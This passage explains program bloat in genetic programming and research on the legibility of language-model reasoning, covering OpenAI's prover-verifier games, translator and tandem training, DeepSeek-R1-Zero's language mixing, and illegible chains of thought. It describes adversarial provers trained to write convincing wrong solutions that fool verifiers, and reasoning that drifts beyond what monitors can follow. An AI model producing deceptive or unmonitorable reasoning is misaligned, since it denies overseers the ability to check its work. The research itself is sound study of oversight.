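In his dissertation, Terence Soule tested the protection theory on three problems in very different fields. He found that protection definitely caused some growth but could not explain all of it, and he proposed a second cause called removal bias. Idle code tends to sit in small pieces near the ends of a tree's branches. When crossover cuts out one of these pieces, the replacement is usually larger, and the child is as fit as its parent. Cutting out a larger piece is more likely to destroy something useful. Successful children are therefore larger on average than their parents. Soule's tests showed that this effect was large enough to explain the remaining growth.

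William Langdon and Riccardo Poli offered a simpler explanation. As with padded proofs, a working program has far more long versions than short ones, so a search will come across more of the long ones. Bloat also requires selection for fitness, even though fitness never measures length. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* cites Tackett's finding that bloat disappears when selection doesn't depend on fitness at all, and that average growth is otherwise proportional to the strength of selection.

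A later theory fits this finding well. On average, crossover removes as much code as it adds, but it also creates many tiny programs. These can't solve the problem, so selection discards them and the average size of the survivors rises. The process then repeats. No single theory of bloat is generally accepted.

### Charging for length

The crudest way to stop bloat is a hard limit on program size. Many early systems copied a parent into the next generation whenever its child was too large. Parents close to the limit had oversized children more often, so they were copied more often, and the population filled with programs just under the limit.

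Parsimony pressure charges for length instead. It replaces a program's fitness *f* with

*f* − *cℓ*

where *ℓ* is the program's length and *c* is a constant. Developers who add length penalties to language models' rewards face a similar problem in choosing the constant. Here is how two values of *c* affect a population of four programs:

| Length | Fitness | Score with *c* = 0.1 | Score with *c* = 0.3 |
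|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 30 | 7 | 4 | −2 |
| 40 | 7 | 3 | −5 |

The programs' mean length is 25 nodes. If their chances of becoming parents are proportional to their fitness, the average parent has a length of (4 × 10 + 6 × 20 + 7 × 30 + 7 × 40)/24, or about 27.1. Crossover leaves the average unchanged, so the next generation will be about 2 nodes longer, even though the 40-node program is no fitter than the 30-node one. With *c* at 0.1, the average parent has a length of (3 × 10 + 4 × 20 + 4 × 30 + 3 × 40)/14, or exactly 25.

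The value 0.1 comes from a general formula. Under this kind of selection, the expected change in mean length is the covariance of length and fitness divided by the mean fitness. Covariance is positive when longer programs tend to be fitter. After the penalty, the covariance of length with the new score is

Cov(*ℓ*, *f* − *cℓ*) = Cov(*ℓ*, *f*) − *c* Var(*ℓ*)

This is zero, and mean length holds steady, when

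*c* = Cov(*ℓ*, *f*) / Var(*ℓ*)

In the example, the covariance is 12.5 and the variance of the lengths is 125, so *c* is 0.1. Both quantities change as the population evolves, so the program has to recalculate *c* in every generation. In one set of experiments, this kept mean size close to its starting value for 500 generations, with slight drift. A variant of the method could make mean size follow a sine wave.

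If *c* is too large, the search favours short programs over fit ones. With *c* at 0.3, the shortest program in the table has the highest score, although it has the lowest fitness. In real runs, too large a penalty makes the population converge on tiny, useless programs. If *c* is too small, the programs still bloat. The right value depends on the problem and many other settings, which is a good reason to calculate it from the population.

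The covariance formula keeps the average program length constant, so it won't shrink a population that is already bloated. If shorter programs are fitter, *c* becomes negative and the formula rewards length. It also trades some fitness for brevity, so in the table, the program with a fitness of 6 gets the same score as the shorter of the two with a fitness of 7.

### Using length only to break ties

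Lexicographic parsimony pressure avoids that trade. It picks the fitter of two programs, and picks the shorter one only if they are equally fit. In the table, it would rank the program of length 30 above the one of length 40, and both above the program with a fitness of 6. It has no constant that could be set too high.

*Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) mathematically analyses this rule, which breaks ties in fitness in favour of the shorter program, on two simple test problems. The algorithm holds one program at a time, makes a random change and keeps the new version unless it is worse. With the rule, the search prunes redundant parts when there are many and easily improves fitness when there are few. Without it, the search still solves both problems efficiently and bloat stays moderate, but the paper recommends some form of bloat control for anyone who wants small solutions.

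Game engines can seldom use such a strict rule, because they only estimate the chance of winning and two estimates are almost never identical. A contributor to the forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* suggested that when the moves' winning chances differ by less than some tiny amount, the engine should play the one that gains more points. Leela's capped bonus is a rough version of this. Exact ties occur in chess endings with few pieces, for which databases called tablebases list the correct result of every position. Leela has an option, off by default, to consider only the winning moves with the shortest distance to the next capture or pawn move. This can't turn a win into a draw, since every move it considers is known to win.

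A verdict-only reward also produces exact ties between correct solutions. But even a rule that prefers shorter programs only to break ties can hurt the search if finding a better program means first keeping longer ones that are no better yet. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) constructs a problem of this kind. Suppose a component improves fitness only once a program contains three copies of it. The first copy makes the program longer but no fitter, so the tie-breaker rejects it and the search never reaches three. Without the tie-breaker, the program could collect the copies by chance. The paper's remedy is a simple crossover that joins two whole programs end to end, so a child can gain several components at once.

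## School mathematics solutions that were right but hard to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (July 2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether rewarding a language model only for right answers makes its solutions harder to follow. They trained a model this way on school word problems, then timed people as they tried to judge its solutions. They also trained a version whose solutions a much weaker model could check. That version was less accurate, and they called the loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

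### Rewarding only the right answer

The problems came from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems that each take a few steps of arithmetic, and from problems ChatGPT wrote in the same style. The model, from the GPT-4 family, had already been lightly trained on mathematical text, including derivations written by people, so its solutions were fairly short and conventional at first. Kirchner and colleagues then trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy gradient method, using a small KL penalty. A program compared each final answer with the known one.

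*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 80% accuracy for the trained model. As accuracy rose, the solutions grew longer because the model began solving each problem in several ways within one response. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible but still ended in the right answer. Accuracy fell sharply at about step 8,000, when the solutions reached the maximum length. A solution that reaches this limit before giving its answer receives no reward, so the limit acted as a length penalty, but only once the solutions were already very long.

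The starting model wrote briefly, so its habits can't explain the extra length. More likely, longer solutions received more reward because solving a problem a second way gives the model a chance to catch an arithmetic mistake. That wouldn't explain why the text became unintelligible. The small KL penalty evidently wasn't enough to keep the wording clear, but Kirchner and colleagues ran no experiment to find out what made the model stop writing clearly.

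### Forty-five seconds to judge a solution

For the human test, 75 contractors judged whether solutions were correct. The solutions came from the starting model and from steps 3,000 and 7,000 of training, before the drop in accuracy. Contractors had 45 seconds per solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and were told to be lenient about language and concentrate on the mathematics. Each saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements, including those on the checkable version's solutions.

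One sample task asks for the total weight of a container of animals. The solution remarks that "the pink frog is a green toad", meaning that the two weigh the same, and then adds up the weights like this:

60 + 30 + 50 + 50 + 50 + 20 = 60 + 30 + 50 + 50 + 70 = 60 + 30 + 50 + 120 = 60 + 30 + 170 = 60 + 200 = 260

The total is right, but a judge has to read 21 numbers to confirm a sum of six.

The contractors could reliably tell right from wrong in the starting model's solutions, but they were slower and less accurate when checking the trained model's. OpenAI's own summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. The decline was greatest on questions that the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most needed.

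It is less clear how much of this decline came from solutions that people couldn't follow. The instructions warned contractors that they might not have time to read everything. At 240 words a minute, a typical speed for silent reading, a person needs 45 seconds to read 180 words and has no time left to check them. A solution that works the problem three ways could be clear and still take too long to check. Kirchner and colleagues didn't run a version of the test without the time limit, which would have separated solutions that were too long from those that were too confusing.

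The scoring may also have counted some sensible judgements as errors. Contractors had to assess the whole solution, but the paper defines a correct solution by its final answer. A contractor who rejected a garbled derivation that happened to reach the right answer would have been wrong by that definition, though many teachers would also reject it.

The choice of problems could also have exaggerated the decline. Kirchner and colleagues left out problems for which a model's 128 sampled solutions were all right or all wrong. A better model gets more of the easy problems right in all 128 samples, so the problems that remain are probably harder to judge. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the checkable version also became more accurate with each round of training, and the contractors got better at judging its solutions.

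### Training a model to be checkable

The method for producing checkable solutions adapts the prover-verifier game, which Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that if the small model could check a solution, a person in a hurry could too.

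They define checkability by two conditions:

- Completeness: the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

The verifier must be sound, meaning that it rejects incorrect solutions, because a verifier that accepted everything would be useless however good the prover was. Developers can't test soundness on unintentional mistakes alone, since the most misleading errors may be rare. So a single model plays two prover roles, with different instructions for each. It earns reward in the helpful role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the adversarial role for incorrect solutions that convince it.

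Kirchner and colleagues prove that completeness and soundness hold exactly when this game has a certain kind of equilibrium, in which the verifier commits to a way of scoring and the provers respond as well as they can. At equilibrium the verifier accepts no wrong solution, because the adversarial prover would write any that it accepted, and the verifier would lose points for misjudging it. The proof assumes that a prover can produce any solution, which a real network can't, and training may never reach the equilibrium.

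The training goes in rounds. The verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains against that verifier on a separate half of the problems. At the start of the next round, both models go back to their original versions, and only the collection of solutions for training the verifier carries over. A type of error that got past one verifier therefore becomes training material for the next. Over the rounds, the adversarial prover needed more and more steps to find errors that still got past the verifier.

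### Convincing or correct

The best-performing reward gave little weight to correctness. For each problem, it subtracted the verifier's mean score for a batch of solutions from each solution's score. A solution that scored at or below the mean got −1, whether its answer was right or wrong. In the helpful role, a solution that scored above the mean got the difference as its reward if its answer was right, and minus the difference if it was wrong.

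The table shows how this works for four invented solutions with a mean score of 0.5. The last column gives a correctness-gated alternative, in which the reward is the verifier's score for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus mean | Reward | Correctness-gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, right | 2 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 2 |
| Convincing, wrong | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
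| Muddled, right | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Muddled, wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −2 |

Under the main reward, a muddled right answer earns less than a convincing wrong one. This violates the theorem's condition that every right answer from the helpful prover must earn more than every wrong one. The reward could also limit accuracy on hard problems, because a prover that can solve a problem only in a muddled way gets −1, the same as for a muddled wrong answer.

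The correctness-gated reward trained worse, although it satisfies the condition and looks like the better design. Kirchner and colleagues think the helpful and adversarial solutions quickly took on different styles, so the verifier could do well by recognising the style without learning to check the mathematics. As evidence, they trained a very small classifier, which could tell the two kinds of solution apart throughout the correctness-gated training. With the main reward, it succeeded easily in the first round but was close to guessing in the last. They acknowledge that they may not have tuned the correctness-gated version well, and they didn't show its solutions to people.

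The verifier's size also mattered. The method worked similarly with verifiers trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover was weak and hard to follow. One solution from that run, to a problem about a man's age, opens with a series of promises to introduce useful concepts and notation and ends with an answer of 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool in later rounds, and the prover became accurate but illegible. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier can be too weak to check anything, while one very similar to the prover makes mistakes that the prover can easily predict. Poor settings could also explain these failures.

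These failures make it hard to know how well the method would work if people judged far more capable models. A developer can't adjust the gap between a person and a prover.

### The legibility tax

By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could judge the starting model's, and the prover solved many more problems. OpenAI says the method achieved half the accuracy gain from training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee report 60% accuracy for the checkable model and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Together, these figures imply that the starting model's accuracy was around 40% and the legibility tax was about 20 percentage points.

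The name follows *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a 2022 post by Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors. Leike distinguishes lost performance, the expense of developing an aligned model, and the extra time before it is ready to use. The 20 points cover only lost performance. A developer would also have to pay for several rounds of training two models.

Checkable solutions weren't especially concise. OpenAI's summary includes a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The starting model solved it in two lines, one for each multiplication. After five rounds of checkability training, the solution first presented Aliya's age as a calculation, although the problem gives it, then worked out the other two ages and repeated the father's age before the final answer. The first step and the repetition are redundant, but they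 let a reader check the solution without looking back at the question.

Several features of the training may have made the legibility tax larger than necessary. Kirchner and colleagues point out that the prover used the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, so any pressure to write clearly also limited how it could reason. The helpful and adversarial roles shared a network, which may be why the helpful role's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. The reward also favoured right answers only weakly, which probably lowered accuracy further.

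Checkability training may not have been necessary to get a legible model with 60% accuracy. The correctness-only model must have passed through 60% on its way to 80%, and its solutions were probably easier to follow then than at the end. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped that training early, but knew of no principled way to decide when. Having people check solutions from both models at equal accuracy would have shown how much the verifier added.

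The paper's weakest human evidence comes from a pilot study, which the researchers describe as potentially flawed. Ten contractors judged solutions from successive rounds in order over a month, so they may have improved with practice or become tired. The main results don't depend on the pilot, but it is the only basis for the claim that people also found the adversarial prover's later errors harder to spot. It also supplied the human results for the equal-sized verifier and for a variant that rewarded only the verifier's score. That variant produced no significant change in how well people judged the solutions.

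Even the main study covers only one set of easy problems with fairly standard solutions, and one family of models whose sizes OpenAI didn't disclose.

### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could turn its working into a legible solution. Kim and Lee built a version of this. They first trained a solver for correctness alone, then a translator that receives the problem and the solver's solution and must write a checkable solution with the same final answer. The translator plays the game against a verifier and an adversarial translator, while the solver stays fixed.

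This also changes the definition of checkability. Originally, a prover had to be correct on every problem to count as checkable. Kim and Lee consider that unnatural, since a model can get some problems wrong and still give easily checked solutions to the others. Their translator only has to preserve the solver's answer, even if it is wrong. When the answer is wrong, the training reverses the reward for an above-average score, so a more convincing version of the solution gets less reward.

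They used Llama-2-7b-chat, an older open model from Meta, as both solver and translator, and a verifier of about a fifth of its size. After eight rounds of training on problems like those in GSM8K, they measured accuracy on 1,024 new ones:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Reproduction of OpenAI's method | 22.3% |

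The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy barely changed. The tax has gone by this measure, but that follows almost directly from the design. A program that copied the solver's solution unchanged would also score 57.0%. Making the solutions more legible is harder, and Kim and Lee didn't test legibility with people. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds.

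The paper's own example suggests that the translator can make a solution harder to check. The problem is to find how many books a library lent over two days if it lent 42 on the first and three times as many on the second. The trained solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168, in a solution that is wordy but easy to follow. The translator's first version also includes the addition. By round eight, the translation gives 42 and 126 as the figures for the two days and then states the answer, 168, without adding them. The adversarial translator's solution from the same round gives the same two figures but answers 126, so a reader has to do the missing addition to tell which solution is right.

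That is a single example, and other translations may be better. But there may also have been little for the translator to fix. Kim and Lee describe the solver's solutions as convoluted, yet the one they print is far easier to follow than the unintelligible text from late in OpenAI's training. They trained the solver by adjusting a small set of added parameters, which may have limited how far its style could drift.

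A matching final answer also doesn't guarantee that the translator kept the solver's argument. The translator could have reached the answer by a different route, or by steps that don't support it. Gu and colleagues' proof shortener also rewrites finished solutions, but Lean can check every step of the new version.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Kim and Lee's study only partly replicates OpenAI's. In both, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall partway through a round of training. Kim and Lee's prover scored about 35 points below the correctness-only solver, a much larger loss than in OpenAI's study, and kept only about a quarter of the accuracy gain, compared with half in OpenAI's. However, Kim and Lee used different models, instructions and training algorithms, gave the adversarial prover the correct answer, and stopped after four rounds. They also suggest that letting the prover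 reason before writing its solution might have reduced the loss. Their result supports the existence of a legibility tax but is weak evidence of its usual size. Because they used no human judges, the evidence for the most important finding, that solutions a small model can check are also easier for people to check, still comes from OpenAI's study.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) also trained provers and verifiers for eight rounds, and followed Kirchner and colleagues in retraining each model from scratch every round. But it points out that OpenAI tried only the 2021 version of the underlying game, which the paper shows has important theoretical limitations.

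### Sharing the work with a weaker model

Another approach has the model write its solutions jointly with a weaker one, without a verifier. West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, count a solution as intelligible to a weaker model if that model can take over at random points without causing failure. During training, one of the two models, chosen at random, writes each stretch of text, and only the stronger one learns. The reward still depends only on the final answer. But if the weaker model can't follow what the stronger one has written, the joint solution will often be wrong, so legibility affects the reward indirectly.

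West and colleagues were responding partly to the hard-to-read, mixed-language reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning. They tested the idea on GSM8K with two versions of Llama 2, which solved 39% and 24% of the problems. The stronger version had learned a notation from the dataset that puts a bracketed copy of each calculation after the equals sign. Its use of this notation fell from 99% to zero within 20 training updates, and its accuracy stayed above the weaker model's. When the weaker model worked in a different language, the stronger one switched to that language.

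This shows that a model will adapt to its partner, but not that its solutions became clearer to people. The bracketed calculations are easy enough to read, but a switch to Bulgarian doesn't help a reader who knows only English.

In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tried the method on competition mathematics with a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The weaker partner was a frozen copy of the model from before training, and the two could swap after any word. Jiao and colleagues decided against limiting swaps to the ends of sentences because the stronger model could then have kept control by never finishing a sentence.

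On its own, the resulting model did as well as one trained with ordinary GRPO. The researchers then made each model take turns with the frozen copy, one reasoning step at a time, and measured the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts. The tandem-trained model kept 99.8% of its solo score, and the GRPO model kept 94.3%. The tandem-trained model's text was also slightly easier for the frozen copy to predict on average, though not on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems.

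So these models became more compatible with a weaker partner without a measurable loss of accuracy. The problem was milder than at OpenAI, since the GRPO model lost less than 6% of its score when it had to share the work. A joint solution can succeed even if the weaker model doesn't understand its partner's reasoning because, as Jiao and colleagues note, either model may correct the other's mistakes or work out part of the problem independently.

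## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and reasoning that people cannot follow

OpenAI's contractors judged solutions that combined the working and the answer in one text. Many later models write a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of words, and then a separate answer for the user. Either can be illegible while the other is clear. An illegible answer is a problem for the user, while illegible reasoning before a clear answer matters mainly to people who want to know how the model reached it, including developers who hope to catch misbehaviour by monitoring the reasoning.

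The standard example of illegible reasoning is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained as an experiment and described in 2025 alongside its more polished successor, DeepSeek-R1.

### Training on right answers alone

Developers usually prepare a model for reinforcement learning by training it on example answers that people wrote or selected. DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero. It started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text, and trained it using rule-based rewards for correct answers and correct format. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) explains that DeepSeek skipped the step because solutions written by people often leave out reflection and checking, so a model that imitates them may miss better ways to reason.

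DeepSeek's questions for this kind of training included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the hardest of five levels in MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from about 55% to 90%. Its reasoning also became longer, and words such as "mistake", "however" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" hardly appeared early on and became frequent only after about 8,000 training steps.

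R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. Its final answers were clear but gave only the result, with no explanation. The reward didn't depend on whether the reasoning was readable, whether it mixed languages, or whether the answer was explained. DeepSeek suspects that the model mixed languages because its base model was trained mostly on Chinese and English text.

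### How DeepSeek made R1 readable

DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as R1-Zero but first gave it a small set of readable examples. To make these examples, DeepSeek collected thousands of questions, had R1-Zero write several solutions to each, and kept the solutions with a right answer and a readable format. It used simple rules to remove repetitive text and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some chains of thought in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

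DeepSeek next trained the model with reinforcement learning, adding a reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek then had the partly trained model write more solutions and kept about 600,000 correct ones for another round of training by example. The company discarded chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

DeepSeek made R1's reasoning easier to follow mainly to improve the product. Users liked reasoning that read like a person thinking aloud, so DeepSeek trained R1 to write that way, and it tends to use "I" where R1-Zero used "we" or avoided pronouns. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it reflects the company's design choices, not human-like intelligence. The training is part of why R1's reasoning is easier to follow, but it doesn't guarantee that the text describes how the model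 reaches its answers.

The supplement compares the two models on three tests:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics competition), accuracy | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests), share of human competitors beaten | 80.4% | 96.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), accuracy | 75.8% | 71.5% |

These scores don't isolate how much readability lowered performance, because R1 was also trained on writing, factual questions and general helpfulness, any of which could have raised or lowered its results.

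### The reward for keeping to one language

The language-consistency reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language, normally the language of the question:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

For example, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, quote QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as it worked on a geometry problem in English: "scaled by the ratio of 相似 triangles". The Chinese word means "similar". Six of the seven words are English, so the language reward is 6/7, or about 0.86. Adding a score of 1 for a right answer gives a total of 1.86, compared with 2 if the fragment were entirely in English.

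Once a model reliably solves a question, GRPO can turn this small difference into a strong penalty, even for a single foreign word. Suppose all 16 solutions to a question are right, 15 are entirely in English and one contains the fragment. Without the language reward, the model would learn nothing from this group. With it, the mixed solution gets an *A* of −3.87 and the others get +0.26. These figures would be the same if the mixed solution were 99% English, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

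Simply adding the accuracy and language rewards also has a drawback, because a wrong solution can still earn the language reward. For a question in English, a correct solution reasoned entirely in Chinese gets 1 + 0, and a wrong solution in English gets 0 + 1, so both get the same total reward.

DeepSeek measured the effect of this reward on a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The language of the model's reasoning became steadily less consistent during training without the reward, but stayed stable with it. The reward made little difference to accuracy on mathematics and slightly lowered accuracy on programming problems.

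The loss in accuracy was small and limited to code. The experiment also used a model other than R1, but later papers often cite it as evidence that R1 itself lost accuracy when DeepSeek discouraged language mixing.

### Does mixing languages help?

Researchers disagree about why the model mixes languages. Li and colleagues argue that mixing helps it reason, so a reward for right answers encourages mixing. The alternative explanation is that the language drifts because the reward doesn't depend on it, and that mixing makes no difference to accuracy or lowers it.

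Some language switches have an obvious use. When QwQ-32B-Preview reasoned in Chinese about dividing by zero, it wrote "undefined" in English, which is less ambiguous than the Chinese equivalents and takes one token instead of two. The model also sometimes changed language completely when it was stuck, which seems to be a reaction to difficulty, and it often failed to solve the problem anyway.

Li and colleagues gave this model 500 competition problems in Chinese and in English. It mixed languages in 77.4% of its responses to the Chinese versions and 0.6% of those to the English versions. When they blocked English words in its responses to the Chinese versions, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. However, the model did better on fill-in questions from China's college entrance exam when it had to keep to Chinese.

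Blocking words is a rough test because the model had learned to continue in English at certain points, and the block forced it into wording it would rarely have chosen. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, that could cause mistakes even if English had no advantage. A fairer test is to train one model with a penalty for mixing languages and one without, so that each can adapt. DeepSeek did this in a small experiment and found that the penalty did not reduce performance in mathematics.

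Li and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict whether a particular switch would help or harm, and let it block or force switches as the model wrote. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the competition problems and 2.9 points on the exam questions, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 across five repeats. So some switches probably help, but the gains are small, and the model was not especially good at choosing when to switch.

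Their most direct evidence about training comes from a small model that they tracked through GRPO. At first, 25% of its responses mixed languages, and these scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.28 for the rest. By step 1,800, every response mixed languages. This looks like ordinary reinforcement of a more successful style, but at step 1,200 the mixed responses scored slightly lower than the others (0.56 versus 0.61), and mixing still took over. By then, 86% of responses were mixed, so the advantage that training gives to a common style may have been enough to make mixing universal. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 64 responses at each step, so none of these differences is very reliable.

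One result from Li and colleagues contradicts DeepSeek's account. R1-Zero mixed languages in 10.9% of its responses to the Chinese problems, while R1, which was trained with the language reward, did so in 27.1%. They always picked the model's most probable next token, which they suggest may explain the discrepancy. DeepSeek warns in its supplement that this method makes such models repeat themselves and gives erratic results.

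Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, tested more languages, using logic puzzles in six and exam questions in 15. Models mixed languages most when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and they mixed more on harder questions. Their final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question. Wang and colleagues find this unsurprising, because training usually supervises or rewards the final answer and leaves the reasoning unconstrained.

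They then restricted which scripts a model could use in its reasoning. When three models had to use the Latin alphabet to reason about Hindi puzzles, their accuracy rose by between 44% and 115% compared with unrestricted reasoning. The models did worst when restricted to the Hindi script. So the choice of language matters a lot when a model is weak in the language of the question. But allowing both Latin and Chinese scripts was no better than allowing only one, which suggests that the benefit comes from reasoning in a language the model is strong in, not from mixing languages.

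The three models were smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's text. Wang and colleagues found that such models generally mixed languages more than the models they were built from. A model can therefore learn to mix languages from examples, without any reinforcement learning of its own. They also found that R1 still mixed languages despite its language reward.

### Abandoning the language of the question

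Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Collapse*, watched a model change languages during training. They translated the school word problems of GSM8K into Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian and used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on one language at a time. The table gives its accuracy on new problems, and the share of words in the language of the question, before and after training:

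| Language | Accuracy | Words in that language |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% |
| Korean | 46.8% → 61.3% | 90.5% → 82.4% |
| Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 97.9% → 0.3% |

In the Ukrainian run, the model switched to English between about steps 100 and 250, and its accuracy rose sharply over the same steps. It could already solve about 80% of the problems when they were in English. The model wasn't rewarded for using English itself, but it earned more reward when it reasoned in English. Many Ukrainian readers couldn't follow the resulting reasoning, though an English speaker would have found it clear.

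Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO amplifies the imbalance between languages in a model's original training data, but that can't be the whole explanation. Another small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, was also better in English than in Ukrainian, at roughly 74% to 35%, yet after the same training 99.3% of its words were still Ukrainian. Training can only reinforce what a model sometimes writes, so perhaps Qwen rarely wrote in English before.

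Harder training problems can cause a model to switch languages. When Park and colleagues trained the Qwen model on Korean word problems alone, it still wrote 94% of its words in Korean after 1,000 steps. When they added harder problems, the share was 14.5% after 2,000 steps. The second run was twice as long, but by its halfway point the model's reasoning on a harder test had already begun to shift away from Korean.

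A language-consistency reward like DeepSeek's almost completely prevented the switch in the Ukrainian run, but it reduced accuracy more than DeepSeek had found. Park and colleagues put the loss at roughly 5 to 10 percentage points, and elsewhere at up to about 30% of the gain from training, which would be about 5 points for Ukrainian. The larger loss makes sense, because a model that is much weaker in Ukrainian gives up its best way of solving the problem when it keeps to that language, while a model that is good at both Chinese and English loses little by keeping to one.

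### Garbled reasoning before a clear answer

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports tests of 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters in their reasoning, but their final answers were perfectly coherent. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less legible reasoning, and legibility was worse on harder questions.

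The R1 test gave the model 100 science questions from GPQA Diamond, without the answer options, and three attempts at each. Another language model, GPT-4o, graded how illegible each chain of thought was, with higher scores for worse text. R1's average was 4.3. One chain about a chemistry problem contains "the number of possible organic products is PHÂN Laoboot".

The result for R1 did not hold up. Anyone can download R1, and many companies run it for customers, but they don't all set it up equally well. A blogger who uses the name nostalgebraist repeated the test with the same code and a different host, and published the results in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*:

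| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Right answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly right. R1 was clearer and more accurate on the new host, so the garbled text probably came from a faulty set-up rather than from R1's training. The original study's author, who posts as Jozdien, called the argument "pretty convincing" and accepted that the paper's evidence did not support some of its claims. Jozdien also said the grader had given some high scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

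The new test covered only R1. Jozdien thinks the QwQ results depend less on the host but isn't confident. Li and colleagues accessed their DeepSeek models through the same online marketplace, OpenRouter, so a poor set-up could also have affected their comparison of R1-Zero with R1.

The original study found some evidence that the illegible passages help. Cutting the reasoning off where it fell below a threshold of legibility reduced accuracy by 53%. But this also removed any useful reasoning that came later, and cutting off a clear chain of thought partway would probably reduce accuracy too.

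On the questions where R1's reasoning had been most garbled, however, 78% of its answers were wrong on the original host, compared with 48% on the new one. Jozdien pointed out in reply that garbled text could still be better than no further reasoning, even if clear text is better than both. Jozdien had also drawn 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found little overall link between legibility and correctness, although clearer reasoning went with better results on some questions and worse results on others. These findings don't explain why a model would produce garbled text instead of clear text.

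### Newer models and better measurements

Some of the oddest reasoning comes from OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model. On the same science questions, nostalgebraist reports that a typical o3 chain of thought starts out peculiar but legible and soon becomes incomprehensible. A comment on the essay *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes the o3 phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that o3 learned this style for efficiency, since an efficient code would hardly use the same word twice in a row. They suggest that the style drifted because nothing in training kept it close to human writing. This is a plausible case of an unrewarded property changing by itself, but nobody outside OpenAI can rerun o3's training to check. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes how hard it is to reproduce such text in open models and the limits of using a language model as the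 judge.

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) gives more direct evidence that rewarding correctness makes reasoning less legible. It compares ways of training a model and grades the legibility of the reasoning on four sets of problems. Training for correctness alone produced the least legible reasoning, 2.1 points below the original model. Training for faithfulness, meaning that the model's answer depends on its stated reasoning, raised legibility by 1.5 points. Scores were in the nineties out of 100, so even the least legible reasoning was far from the unintelligible text that OpenAI saw on school mathematics.

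The grading method comes from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). A language model scores whether a person could follow the reasoning and, separately, whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. The second score is needed because a chain of thought can be easy to read but omit the decisive step.

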